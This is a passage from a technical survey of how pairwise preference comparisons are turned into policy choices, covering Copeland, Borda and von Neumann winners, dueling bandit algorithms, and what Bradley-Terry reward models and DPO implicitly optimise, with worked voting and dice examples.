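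Few patients survived under any policy, which limited what the methods could learn from comparisons. If 80% of patients die under both policies, 64% of pairs consist of two patients who died, and the rule can't rank them. Busa-Fekete and colleagues therefore ran a second version with a lower risk of death. The two methods that learned from comparisons now had the highest survival rates, although they earned no more reward than the constant and random doses. The researchers concluded that the reward did not express the real goal. Put another way, only the comparison rule gave absolute priority to survival, so each type of method did well on what it was trained to do.

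The experiment is therefore better evidence for comparing patients in this way than for the Copeland score. Busa-Fekete and colleagues didn't report whether the policies formed cycles or had a Condorcet winner. They also didn't try another winner concept with the same comparisons, and they acknowledge that the Copeland score may not be the best choice. No human judged any of the trajectories.

The settings were also too loose for the formal guarantee to mean much. The allowed error was 0.2. The cap on runs started at 3 and rose by a quarter whenever a race ended unfinished, up to 100. With seven policies and the interval formula given above, even a policy that wins every comparison needs about 19 runs before the race can confirm a single win, so the early generations must have ended with no confirmed results. The search still found good policies, perhaps because later generations can correct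 a poor choice in an earlier one.

### Narrow wins and near-ties

The size of a victory does not matter under either definition. Suppose a policy like the earlier gamble beats each of nine rivals with probability 0.51 but fails disastrously the rest of the time. It is the Condorcet winner, even if one rival always produces a very good outcome and beats each of the other eight with probability 0.95.

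The same loss of information causes the three-way tie in the five-rater example, where A beats B by a large margin but gets the same Copeland score as it would for a narrow win.

Results close to one half have the opposite problem, because a tiny difference can change the winner. Response 4 in the first table beats response 3 with probability 0.51. If the probability were 0.49, there would be no Condorcet winner, and responses 3 and 4 would tie for the highest Copeland score with two wins each. As calculated earlier, telling these two cases apart takes nearly 20,000 comparisons of that pair.

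Busa-Fekete and colleagues assume that no win probability is exactly one half and argue that exact ties almost never happen in practice. That may be true, but near-ties are enough to make a race slow, and an evolutionary search tends to produce them. As the search closes in on a good policy, the candidates become more alike and their win probabilities move towards one half, so the race slows down as the choice between them comes to matter less. One could treat any win probability between 0.48 and 0.52 as a tie, but the Copeland scores would then depend on the range the designer chooses.

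### Policies that vary continuously

Counting victories requires a finite set of policies. If a policy has a parameter that can take any value between 0 and 1, it may beat infinitely many others, and so may its opponents. The racing algorithm avoids this by scoring only the few candidates in each generation, so a policy's score depends on which other candidates are in its generation.

Suppose we add a policy D to the five-rater example, and all five raters prefer B to D. Without changing how they order A, B and C, two raters now rank the policies A, B, D, C, one ranks them B, D, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B, D. D loses to A and B but beats C by three to two. A and B now have two wins each, while C and D have one, so adding D has removed C from the three-way tie even though every rater considers D worse than B.

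A designer could instead measure the share of the parameter range that each policy beats, but this share depends on how the designer parameterizes the policies. Suppose the parameter runs from 0 to 1, policy U beats every setting below 0.6, and policy V beats every setting above 0.3. U beats 60% of the range and V beats 70%, so V has the higher score. If the designer describes the same policies by the square root of the parameter, the boundaries move to about 0.77 and 0.55, so U beats 77% of the range and V only 45%. A Copeland score for a continuous family therefore needs a stated and justified weighting of the policies.

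### Finding the winner with fewer comparisons

The race is designed to settle nearly every pair that could affect the ranking. A learner that only needs to find the best candidate can choose its comparisons more selectively. This is the dueling bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks two of K options and sees which one wins. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys the algorithms for it. The usual performance measure is regret, which adds up how far the chosen options fall short of the best one. When the best option is a Condorcet winner, the regret of one comparison is the winner's average probability of beating the two chosen options, minus one half. It is zero when the learner picks the winner for both options.

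Early algorithms assumed that the options had a consistent order and satisfied strong stochastic transitivity, but later ones need only a Condorcet winner. Relative Upper Confidence Bound, for example, keeps a list of options that could still be the winner, given the uncertainty in the results so far, and picks one at random for the next comparison. After T comparisons among K options, its regret grows in proportion to K² + K log T. The survey also describes Relative Minimum Empirical Divergence, whose regret grows with K log T and matches the theoretical minimum when T is large.

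These algorithms save effort because one defeat is enough to rule out an option as the Condorcet winner. Karnin's 2016 method, cited in the survey, uses this directly. It first finds a likely winner and, for each other option, the rival that beats it most clearly. It then checks only those defeats. If an option barely loses to one rival and clearly loses to another, it needs no further comparisons with the first rival.

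An option can lose to one rival and still be a Copeland winner, so the learner can't rule it out after a single defeat. The learner has to establish how many rivals each leading option beats, and that count may depend on a near-tie. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues, 2015) proposed two algorithms for this problem that work whether or not a Condorcet winner exists. Here, regret measures how far the Copeland scores of the chosen options fall below the highest score.

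"Copeland Dueling Bandits" presents two algorithms. Copeland Confidence Bound, which suits small numbers of options, picks an option that would be a Copeland winner if the uncertain results turned out in its favor, then compares it with a rival that could disprove this. Scalable Copeland Bandits estimates an option's score from its results against randomly drawn rivals, so it doesn't have to settle every pair. For K options and T comparisons, both have regret bounds that grow with K log T, whereas the bounds for earlier methods without restrictive assumptions grew with K² log T. With 100 options, the new bounds are smaller by a factor of 100, ignoring constants. Those constants grow as win probabilities approach one half, so the bounds are still high when options are nearly tied.

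## The Borda winner: average win probability against chosen opponents

In the five-rater example, A, B and C have one win each, so the Copeland score can't separate them. The Borda score can, because it also depends on how large the wins are. It is a policy's average win probability against a stated distribution of opponents. If μ(j) is the weight on opponent j, the Borda score of policy i is

Borda(i) = the sum, over all opponents j, of μ(j) × P(i, j)

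and the Borda winner is the policy with the highest score. By default, all the candidates have equal weight.

| | against A | against B | against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| **B** | 0.2 | – | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| **C** | 0.6 | 0.4 | – | 0.5 |

A is the Borda winner, although three of the five raters prefer C to A.

The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the rule for elections in the eighteenth century. With three candidates, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their last. The five raters give A 6 points, C 5 and B 4. Dividing these totals by 10 (five raters times two opponents) gives the scores in the table.

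The table leaves out matches of a policy against itself. Counting them as ties changes the scores to 0.567, 0.5 and 0.433 but keeps their order. When the weights are unequal, the average has to include self-matches, because otherwise each policy would face a different mix of opponents.

With equal weights, the candidates' scores average one half. A policy that loses to every rival scores less than that, so it cannot be the Borda winner.

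### Turning comparisons into a reward

Once a designer has fixed the opponents, every trajectory has a reward, namely its own chance of winning:

r(τ) = the average of p(τ, τ′) over trajectories τ′ from the opponents

A policy's Borda score is the average of r(τ) over its trajectories τ, so ordinary reinforcement learning can maximize it as an expected reward, without the Bradley-Terry model. After each run of the policy, the developer draws an opponent, runs it and asks a rater to compare the two trajectories. The policy receives a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and one half for a tie. For a given trajectory τ, the average of these rewards is r(τ).

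In the dice example, an equal mix of the policies X, Y and Z produces each number from 1 to 9 equally often, so outcome k has a reward of (k − 0.5)/9. Each die has an average outcome of 5, so all three policies have a Borda score of 0.5, even though they beat each other in a cycle.

The score is also linear in the policy. A randomized policy that follows A with probability q and B otherwise scores q times A's score plus (1 − q) times B's, which is never more than the higher of the two scores. So among a finite list of policies and their mixtures, some non-randomized policy always has the highest score. For a language model, that policy gives the highest-scoring response to each prompt.

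Some training methods for language models use this objective directly. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse one called Identity Preference Optimization. It maximizes the win probability against a chosen distribution of responses, minus a penalty for straying from a reference policy. The best policy gives response i with a probability proportional to

(reference probability of i) × exp(β × Borda(i))

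where a larger β means a weaker penalty. In the five-rater example, with equal opponents, an even reference policy and β = 10, the trained policy gives A's response 56% of the time, C's 29% and B's 15%. The policy is random only because of the penalty. As β grows, it approaches always giving A's response.

### Different opponents, different winners

If B is the only opponent, A is best, with a score of 0.8. B is best against C alone, and C is best against A alone, each with a score of 0.6. A developer who starts with A and always trains against the latest winner will get C, then B, then A again, even though each new policy beats its predecessor with probability at least 0.6.

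Chen and colleagues prove that a similar problem can occur in repeated preference training, where each trained policy supplies opponents for the next round and may become the new reference. Training can oscillate indefinitely if preferences are cyclic, updates are large, and most opponents come from the latest policy. They also identify settings that guarantee convergence.

Mixing the opponents avoids such abrupt changes, but the winner still depends on the mix. In the five-rater example, A has the highest score if B makes up more than 20% of the opponents and C less than 60%. Outside that range, B or C can win.

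Equal weights are an obvious default for a short list of candidates, but they have no natural meaning for a continuous family of policies. As with the Copeland score, weights that are uniform over a parameter are not uniform over its square root, even though both describe the same policies. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other candidate. This prevents many near-identical responses from dominating the average, but someone still has to decide how to measure the distance between responses.

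Another common choice of opponent is a fixed reference policy. The win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, for example, is a Borda score with one opponent. A fixed reference gives developers a stable target and only one opponent to run. However, the policy that does best against the reference may do badly against every other policy. If C is the reference, B scores highest, even though four of the five raters prefer A to B.

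Small changes in the opponents can matter even without a cycle. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user, each following the Bradley-Terry model.

| | Reward for first type | Reward for second type | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Response 1** | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| **Response 2** | 1 | 9 | 5 |
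| **Response 3** | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Responses 1 and 2 appear equally often as opponents. Response 2 has the highest Borda score when response 3 makes up 2% of the opponents, but response 1 does when response 3 makes up 4%. Collecting more comparisons can't resolve this difference, because each result is correct for its mix of opponents.

The switch happens because response 1 loses only narrowly to response 2, which beats it with probability 0.502, but does better against response 3, winning with probability 0.575 compared with 0.520 for response 2. Once response 3 makes up more than about 3.7% of the opponents, response 1 has the higher average win probability. With equal weights, response 1 is the Borda winner, although response 2 beats both of its rivals and has the highest average reward.

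### Passing over a Condorcet winner

Response 2 is a Condorcet winner but does not have the highest Borda score. Akash, Gajane and Singh (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits*, explain that this can happen when the Condorcet winner beats every other option narrowly, while another option loses to it narrowly but beats the rest by a wide margin. For example, A might beat both B and C with probability 0.51, while B beats C with probability 0.95.

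| | against A | against B | against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| **B** | 0.49 | – | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| **C** | 0.49 | 0.05 | – | 0.27 |

B wins by a wide margin. A developer might well accept this result, since B is almost as good as A in a direct comparison and beats C far more reliably. But the result depends on including C, which loses to both A and B. If C makes up less than 2.2% of the opponents, A has the highest score, so dropping C changes the winner.

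The same thing can happen in a small vote. Suppose three people rank the colours blue, red, green and two rank them red, green, blue. Because nobody ranks red last, it wins with 7 Borda points to blue's 6, although a majority prefers blue to each rival.

Akash and colleagues prove that the Borda score cannot pass over a Condorcet winner if the win probabilities satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Let W be the Condorcet winner and i any other policy. The proof compares their results against each opponent j:

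1. If i beats or ties with j, then W beats i and i does at least as well as j, so strong transitivity requires P(W, j) to be at least P(i, j).
2. If i loses to j, then P(i, j) is below one half, while P(W, j) is at least one half.
3. W therefore does at least as well as i against every opponent, so its average is at least as high.

The example with scores of 0.51 and 0.72 violates the condition in step 1. A beats B, and B beats C with probability 0.95, so the condition requires A to beat C with probability at least 0.95, but the actual probability is 0.51.

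Akash and colleagues state the result for equal weights, but their proof compares the policies opponent by opponent, so it works for any weights. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that, under strong transitivity, Borda scores never reverse the order of any two policies, whatever the opponents.

Without strong transitivity, no fixed choice of opponents guarantees that the Condorcet winner has the highest average win probability. Chen and colleagues prove this for every opponent distribution that gives some weight to each response. They also construct preference matrices without cycles in which the best response can rank anywhere except last, depending on the opponents.

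For any single matrix with a Condorcet winner, that winner ranks first under some opponent distribution. For example, if the distribution puts nearly all its weight on the winner, the winner scores about one half and every other policy scores less. A designer who could do this would already know the winner, though Chen and colleagues suggest estimating the matrix first and then choosing the opponents.

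### Why reward models rank by Borda score

A developer who fits an ordinary reward model also uses the Borda score, perhaps without realizing it. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) consider raters whose answers depend on "hidden context", meaning information that the reward model doesn't receive, such as who the rater is. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled answers ranks responses by Borda score.

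The proof follows from how fitting works:

1. At the best fit, a tiny change in any one reward no longer makes the recorded choices more probable.
2. For each response y, this means that the average of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))) over opponents z equals the average of P(y, z). The first average is the model's predicted win rate for y, and the second is y's Borda score.
3. The predicted win rate rises with r(y), and the formula is the same for every response. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

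In the five-rater example, the fitted rewards are 0.27 for A, 0 for C and −0.27 for B.

| Pair | Share of raters | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| B over C | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| C over A | 0.60 | 0.43 |

The model reproduces all three Borda scores exactly, but it predicts the wrong majority in two of the three pairs. More data would not correct this, because no set of rewards can reproduce a cycle.

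Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in step 2 to Ernst Zermelo, and note that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it. All three assumed that the comparisons really came from a Bradley-Terry model. Siththaranjan and colleagues apply the result to raters who disagree.

Their theorem assumes a finite set of responses, unlimited comparisons with every pair compared equally often, and a reward model that can assign any reward to each response. If one response wins every comparison, its best-fitting reward is infinite, so they add a small penalty on large rewards, which does not change the ranking.

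Halpern and colleagues relax the assumption about pairs by letting the developer draw both responses independently from any distribution, which then sets the opponent weights. In practice, the opponents are often replies that a language model happened to generate, so the procedure that produced the dataset also determined the opponents.

Other uneven samples can also make the reward ranking differ from the Borda ranking, as *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) points out. If the data contain no comparisons of A with B, the model can fit the remaining two results exactly by giving B a higher reward than C and C a higher reward than A. This ranking is the reverse of the Borda ranking.

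With limited data, the estimated scores also contain errors. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) bounds these errors when each of n users compares d pairs. The bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, but increasing d reduces it only up to a point, around 100 pairs per user when there are ten equally common responses. After that, only adding users reduces it.

A neural network cannot set each response's reward independently, because the same parameters determine all of them. Halpern and colleagues survey proofs that a restricted reward model can rank one response above another even if every rater prefers the second. In an extreme case, the reward depends only on length. If raters prefer the longer reply in nearly every pair, the model will also give the longer reply a higher reward in the one pair where they all prefer the shorter one. The true Borda score always ranks a unanimously preferred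 response above the alternative.

How developers prepare the data can also change the winner concept. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent projects replace the raters' votes on each pair with a single majority label. Each win probability then becomes 0 or 1, and averaging them amounts to counting victories, so the fitted model ranks by Copeland score. In the five-rater example, the model would give A, B and C equal rewards.

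Shirali and colleagues extend the theorem to Direct Preference Optimization, a popular method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. With enough data, the responses whose probability rises most relative to the reference policy are those with the highest Borda scores.

The theorem covers rankings of individual responses, not of random policies. For example, suppose raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and the possible outcomes have rewards of 6, 3 and −100. The fitted model recovers the differences between these rewards, so it ranks a steady policy that always returns 3 above a gamble that returns 6 with probability 0.6 and −100 otherwise. But the gamble has the higher Borda score against the three outcomes in equal proportions, at 0.56 compared with 0.52 for the steady policy. Both methods rank the three outcomes in the same order, but the Borda score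 compresses the gap between the −100 outcome and the other two.

### Strong preferences and compromise choices

Siththaranjan and colleagues explain this compression by rewriting the Borda score. With equal weights and raters who always choose the response they value more, a response's Borda score is its average percentile in the raters' rankings. A rater who finds a response slightly better than the rest and a rater whose life depends on it both rank it first, so they contribute equally to its score.

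They illustrate the danger with a hypothetical assistant for college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users find the information a minor nuisance and the other 20% badly need it, leaving it out has the higher Borda score, even though including it would do more good on average.

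The same insensitivity can be useful, because it stops a small group with extreme preferences from dominating the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda score and average utility usually rank responses in the same order if disagreement is the same kind of independent random noise for every response.

A related criticism is that the Borda score favours bland compromises. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of users strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. The medium summary has the highest Borda score but the lowest average reward. But it is also the Condorcet winner, beating each of the others with probability 0.503. Any method based only on majority support would also choose it, so the problem comes from what the comparisons record rather than from averaging them.

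Shirali and colleagues also analysed a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated rewards for the four possible answers separately for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else, then modelled comparisons between the answers. On the scale from "very likely" to "not at all likely", the third answer was the Borda winner, although it was no group's first choice. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. Shifting a fifth of the opponent weight between answers changed the Borda winner. Because the comparisons are modelled and the researchers selected the question, the analysis shows that the effect can occur with realistic opinions but not how often it does.

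Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters may gain by misreporting their preferences. In the five-rater example, A wins, which is the last choice of the rater who ranks B, C, A. If that rater claims to rank C, B, A instead, C's total rises from 5 points to 6 and ties A's. The lie can only help the rater, because they prefer C to A.

### Learning the Borda winner

A learner can estimate a policy's Borda score without estimating the win probability for every pair. It compares the policy with opponents drawn at random and records the share of wins. The bound given earlier for a single win probability also applies to this estimate, regardless of the number of opponents.

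Near-ties between policies also affect the Borda score less than the Copeland score. If a policy's win probability against one opponent falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the policy loses a whole victory under the Copeland rule, but with ten equally weighted candidates its Borda score falls by only about 0.002. Two policies can still have almost equal Borda scores, and separating them then takes many comparisons.

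In the dueling bandit problem, where poor choices count against the learner while it is still learning, the Borda winner is harder to find than a Condorcet winner. Borda regret measures how far the Borda scores of the two chosen options fall short of the best score. To estimate an option's average win probability against all the others, the learner must keep comparing it with opponents it already knows are poor, and each of these comparisons adds to the regret.

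According to Akash and colleagues, the theoretical minimum regret for both Condorcet and Borda winners grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons if the win probabilities stay fixed. But each inferior option adds to that regret in proportion to 1/Δ for a Condorcet winner and 1/Δ² for a Borda winner, where Δ is the option's shortfall from the best one. For a shortfall of 0.05, these factors are 20 and 400.

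If the win probabilities can change arbitrarily from one comparison to the next, the minimum regret after T comparisons of K options grows as √(KT) for a Condorcet winner and as K^(1/3) × T^(2/3) for a Borda winner. With ten options and a million comparisons, ignoring constants, the regret is about 3,200 for a Condorcet winner and 21,500 for a Borda winner.

Their Borda algorithm doesn't require advance knowledge of whether the probabilities will change. It first compares every pair repeatedly, which takes about 22,000 comparisons in this example. It then tests the remaining options against random opponents and drops any whose score is clearly too low. Meanwhile, it checks whether the results still match the early estimates. If they don't, it switches permanently to a method designed for changing preferences. When preferences do change, its regret bound grows almost as slowly as the theoretical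 minimum over a long run. When they stay fixed, the bound is about K times the minimum, plus the regret from the initial comparisons.

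## The von Neumann winner: a randomized policy that no policy beats

In the five-rater example, every policy loses to some rival. A developer can avoid this by choosing among the policies at random. Suppose the developer follows A with probability 0.2, B with probability 0.2 and C with probability 0.6. The table shows how to calculate this mixture's chance of winning against each opponent.

| Opponent | When following A | When following B | When following C | Win probability |
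|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.6 × 0.6 | 0.5 |
| **B** | 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.6 × 0.4 | 0.5 |
| **C** | 0.2 × 0.4 | 0.2 × 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.5 |

The mixture ties with all three policies. It is a von Neumann winner, which is a randomized policy whose win probability against every candidate is at least one half. If w(i) is the probability of following policy i, and M(i, j) is the margin of i over j, the condition is

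the sum, over all policies i, of w(i) × M(i, j) ≥ 0 for every candidate j

Randomized opponents can't beat the mixture either, because its margin against them is an average of its margins against single policies.

### Why a von Neumann winner always exists

In a two-player game, each player chooses a policy from the same list. The first player's payoff is the margin of their policy over the second player's, and the second player's payoff is the negative of that margin. The game is zero-sum because the payoffs always cancel, and symmetric because swapping the two policies swaps the payoffs.

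Announcing a policy first is a disadvantage when there is a cycle. In the five-rater example, a player who announces A loses 0.2 against C, one who announces B loses 0.6 against A, and one who announces C loses 0.2 against B. The disadvantage disappears if the player announces only the probability of each policy and draws the policy after the opponent has chosen. John von Neumann proved this for all finite zero-sum games in 1928. According to his minimax theorem, the highest average payoff the first player can guarantee equals the lowest limit the second player can impose on it.

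The existence of a von Neumann winner follows in four steps:

1. Let v be the highest average payment that the first player can guarantee by choosing the right probabilities.
2. The game is symmetric, so v is also the most that the second player can guarantee. The lowest limit on the first player's payment is therefore −v.
3. By the minimax theorem, this limit equals the first player's guarantee, so −v = v, which means that v = 0.
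4. The probabilities that guarantee the first player at least 0 have a margin of at least 0 against every policy, so they define a von Neumann winner.

The proof works without rewards, transitive preferences or even consistent raters, but it needs a finite list of policies. Suppose that policy 1 always produces the number 1, policy 2 always produces 2, and so on without end, and that raters prefer higher numbers. Any randomized policy produces numbers below some n more than half the time, so policy n beats it.

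Busa-Fekete and colleagues prove that this can't happen for policies with adjustable parameters if the parameters stay within a closed, bounded region and small changes to them have small effects. Some randomized policy is then a weak Condorcet winner, meaning no other policy, randomized or not, beats it. The proof uses an extension of the minimax argument to games with infinitely many choices. Unlike the Copeland and Borda scores for a continuous family, this result doesn't depend on how the designer weights the parameter range.

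Wang and colleagues point out that an earlier analysis of preference-based learning makes a weaker assumption than it seems to. It assumes that a Condorcet winner exists, but it allows the winner to be randomized, so the assumption always holds.

### The weights in a three-way cycle

Suppose that A beats B by a margin of x, B beats C by y and C beats A by z. The margins of a mixture against the three policies are

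against A: w(C) × z − w(B) × x

against B: w(A) × x − w(C) × y

against C: w(B) × y − w(A) × z

If the mixture is a von Neumann winner, none of its margins against individual policies can be negative. The average of these margins, weighted by the mixture's own weights, is its margin against itself, which is 0. Its margin against any policy with a positive weight must therefore be 0.

All three policies must have a positive weight. If A had none, for example, the mixture would contain nothing that beats B. It could then contain no C either, because B beats C. That would leave only B, which loses to A. All three margins are therefore 0, and the only solution is

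w(A) = y / (x + y + z), w(B) = z / (x + y + z), w(C) = x / (x + y + z)

Each policy's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the five-rater example, x is 0.6 and y and z are both 0.2, so the weights are 0.2 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.6 for C. In the original dice example, all three margins are equal, so each die has a weight of one third.

C has the largest weight even though the three policies tie on Copeland score and A is the Borda winner. A beats B by 0.6 but loses to C by only 0.2, so the mixture needs three parts of C for each part of B to avoid losing to A. B beats C by only 0.2, so one part of A is enough to offset three parts of C when the mixture faces B.

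A larger weight doesn't mean that a policy is better. Suppose that one of the two raters who rank the policies in the order A, B, C claims to prefer B to A. A's margin over B falls from 0.6 to 0.2, so all three weights become one third. By ranking A lower, the rater has raised the weight of A, their favourite, from 0.2 to 0.33 and cut the weight of C, their last choice, from 0.6 to 0.33. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig note in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) that this kind of manipulation is impossible when there is a Condorcet winner.

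### Which policies receive weight

When a Condorcet winner exists, it is the only von Neumann winner. More generally, Liu and colleagues prove that, if no pair of policies ties, a von Neumann winner randomizes only over policies in the Smith set, the smallest set whose members all beat every policy outside it.

To see why, suppose that a mixture gives some weight to policies outside the Smith set. If it gives them all the weight, any member of the Smith set beats it. Otherwise, removing them and scaling up the remaining weights gives a new mixture. The new mixture ties with the Smith set part of the old one, because the two are identical, and it beats the policies that were removed, so it beats the old mixture overall. In both cases, the old mixture isn't a von Neumann winner.

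If no two policies tie, a von Neumann winner is randomized only when there is no Condorcet winner. It then mixes at least three policies, because a mixture of two would lose to whichever of them beats the other.

The von Neumann winner doesn't have to use every response in the Smith set. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses, where every win has probability 2/3. Response 1 beats 2, response 2 beats 3 and 4, response 3 beats 1 and 4, and response 4 beats 1. All four are in the Smith set, but the von Neumann winner uses only the first three, each with probability 1/3. This mixture beats response 4 with probability 5/9.

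Brandl and colleagues note that a candidate receives no weight if there is another candidate that every rater prefers to it. Adding policy D, which every rater considers worse than B, to the five-rater example changed the Copeland winners but doesn't change the von Neumann winner. D gets no weight, and the original mixture beats D with probability 0.6.

### Drawing a policy for the whole run

The definition assumes that the developer draws a policy once and follows it for the whole run. Drawing a policy again at every step can produce very different behaviour.

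Suppose a car must make two moves to get around a tree. One policy goes left both times and the other goes right both times. A car that changes sides halfway hits the tree. Raters like the two sides equally and prefer either to a crash. If the car picks one policy at random for the whole run, it never crashes, and it wins half its comparisons with the policy that always goes left. If it picks again at each step, it crashes half the time, and its win probability against that policy falls to 0.25.

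A policy with memory can avoid this by picking a side at random and then sticking to it. Wang and colleagues distinguish Markov policies, which depend only on the current state, from general policies, which can depend on the whole history. A language model chooses each word based on the words before it, so it can in principle reproduce any mixture of complete responses by randomizing one word at a time.

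If every combination of responses across prompts is available, using a von Neumann winner for each prompt produces a von Neumann winner overall, because the overall win probability is an average over prompts. A limited collection of policies may not contain the right combinations, so Dudík and colleagues apply the definition to whole policies, using their average margins over contexts.

### A repeatedly rediscovered idea

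Germain Kreweras described an early version at seminars in the 1960s. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, point out that his version uses the direction of each majority but ignores its size. It would therefore give A, B and C equal weights in the five-rater example. With the actual win probabilities, that mixture beats A only 43% of the time.

Peter Fishburn studied the idea in more detail in 1984. His version can use the margins themselves, and its solutions are known as maximal lotteries. Between 1992 and 2010, political scientists, economists, mathematicians and computer scientists each rediscovered the idea or a variant of it. Dudík and colleagues named it the "von Neumann winner" in 2015, when they applied it to learning policies from comparisons. Munos and colleagues later applied it to language models in their work on Nash learning from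 human feedback.

### Two requirements that single it out

Brandl and colleagues identify two requirements for rules that turn raters' rankings into probabilities for the candidates. Together, these requirements lead to the von Neumann winner.

The first is population-consistency, which requires that if two separate groups of raters would each accept the same set of probabilities, the combined group accepts it too. The von Neumann winner satisfies this because the combined group's margins are weighted averages of the two groups' margins, so a mixture with no negative margin in either group can't have one in the combined group.

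The second is composition-consistency, which concerns variants of a candidate. Candidates are variants if every rater ranks them next to each other, as raters might with several wordings of the same answer. Adding a variant must not change the probability of any candidate outside the set of variants. Within the set, the rule must divide the probability as if the variants were the only candidates. For example, suppose the rule would choose the first of two variants with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3 if there were no other candidates. If the two have a total probability of 1/2 when other candidates are included, their probabilities must be 1/3 and 1/6.

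Under mild technical conditions, no rule that only names the winning candidates meets both requirements. Borda's rule, for instance, meets the first but not the second. Some rules that always choose a Condorcet winner meet the second, but none meets the first unless it uses probabilities. Brandl and colleagues prove that the rule that returns all von Neumann winners is the only probabilistic rule that meets both. They present it as one possible resolution of the eighteenth-century dispute between Borda and Condorcet.

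The original proof describes raters only as fractions of a population. Brandl and Brandt extend it to a finite number of individual raters. They also show that the result depends on an unlimited supply of possible candidates. If the supply is limited to any fixed number of five or more, another rule can also meet both requirements, though the probabilities it allows are still approximately those of a von Neumann winner.

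The theorem is persuasive only to someone who accepts both requirements. Composition-consistency seems reasonable for language models, which can reword one answer in many ways. Population-consistency is useful to a developer who combines ratings from several sources. Neither requirement reflects how strongly the raters feel.

### What a guarantee of one half is worth

No policy can guarantee a win probability above 0.5, because an opponent could always copy it. In the five-rater example, A and C each have a win probability of 0.4 against their toughest opponent, B has 0.2, and an equal mixture of the three has 0.43. The von Neumann winner raises this minimum to 0.5, and it can do better against policies outside the mixture, as it does against D.

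A higher guarantee is possible if users can choose among several responses. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) looks for policies that, given enough responses, almost always offer the user something better than a rival's single response. It proves that drawing repeatedly from the von Neumann winner doesn't achieve this, but that the equilibrium of a different game does. Suppose there are only two possible responses and 51% of users prefer the first. The von Neumann winner always gives the first response, so extra draws only repeat it, and the other 49% never get the one they want.

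Another objection is that each user receives the output of A, B or C rather than a mixture, and each of these policies loses to some rival. If the draw selects C, three of the five raters would rather have had B. The guarantee holds only against a rival chosen without knowledge of the draw. A developer who draws one policy and gives it to every user for the next year therefore loses the benefit of randomizing. If the developer makes a new draw for each conversation, no fixed alternative wins more than half the comparisons overall.

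*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* describes the aim as a policy that wins on average against any opponent. Such a policy may still do badly on particular prompts or with particular groups of raters.

### Unstable weights and a stable guarantee

The weights depend on the ratios between margins, so when the margins are small, a slight change in one of them can change the weights a lot. If each policy in a three-way cycle beats the next with probability 0.51, all the weights are one third. If one of these probabilities increases to 0.52, the weight on the policy outside that match rises to one half.

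The weights jump further in the Bradley-Terry version of the dice example. They start at about 0.48 for X, 0.48 for Y and 0.04 for Z. Multiplying all the rewards by 0.9 turns X's narrow win over Y into a narrow loss, so Y becomes the Condorcet winner and gets all the weight.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) finds the same sensitivity when the mix of users changes. In its example, users in two language groups compare three models. A small change in the relative size of the groups can shift the weights even if every majority stays the same. The paper proposes choosing the weights with the best worst-case result over a range of plausible user populations. This protects against errors about who the users are, but the guarantee may be less than one half for some of those populations.

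The guarantee is much more stable than the weights. A mixture's win probability is an average of its members' win probabilities, so if none of these changes by more than 0.01, the old mixture still wins at least 49% of the time against every candidate. In the dice example, the old mixture would still win at least 49.8% of the time after the rewards changed. Unstable weights are therefore a problem for someone who wants to interpret them as a ranking, but less of a problem for someone who only wants a policy that is hard to beat.

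A developer who needs stable weights can add a penalty to the game, such as one that discourages putting too much weight on any single policy. Ma and colleagues show that a suitable penalty produces a unique solution whose weights change at most in proportion to changes in the margins. A stronger penalty makes the weights change less. But the penalty can also lower the solution's win probability against some rivals to below one half.

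Without a penalty, there can be more than one von Neumann winner. Brandl and Brandt note that there is only one if an odd number of raters each rank all the candidates without ties. So if an even number of such raters produces several winners, adding one more, whatever their ranking, leaves a single winner.

### Choosing by lot

People may object to leaving a decision to chance. Brandl and colleagues acknowledge that many would see a lottery for the US presidency as a failure of democracy. They suggest that acceptance depends partly on how much randomness the rule introduces in practice. The von Neumann winner is random only when there is no Condorcet winner, whereas adopting a randomly selected voter's first choice leaves the outcome to chance in almost every election.

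Whether people accept a lottery also depends on how often the group makes the decision. Someone who dislikes risk may reject a lottery over a single important outcome, even if its average result is better. The risk matters less to coworkers who use a lottery every day to decide where to have lunch, because good and bad draws tend to balance out. Brandl and colleagues also suggest treating the probabilities as shares of something divisible, such as time or money.

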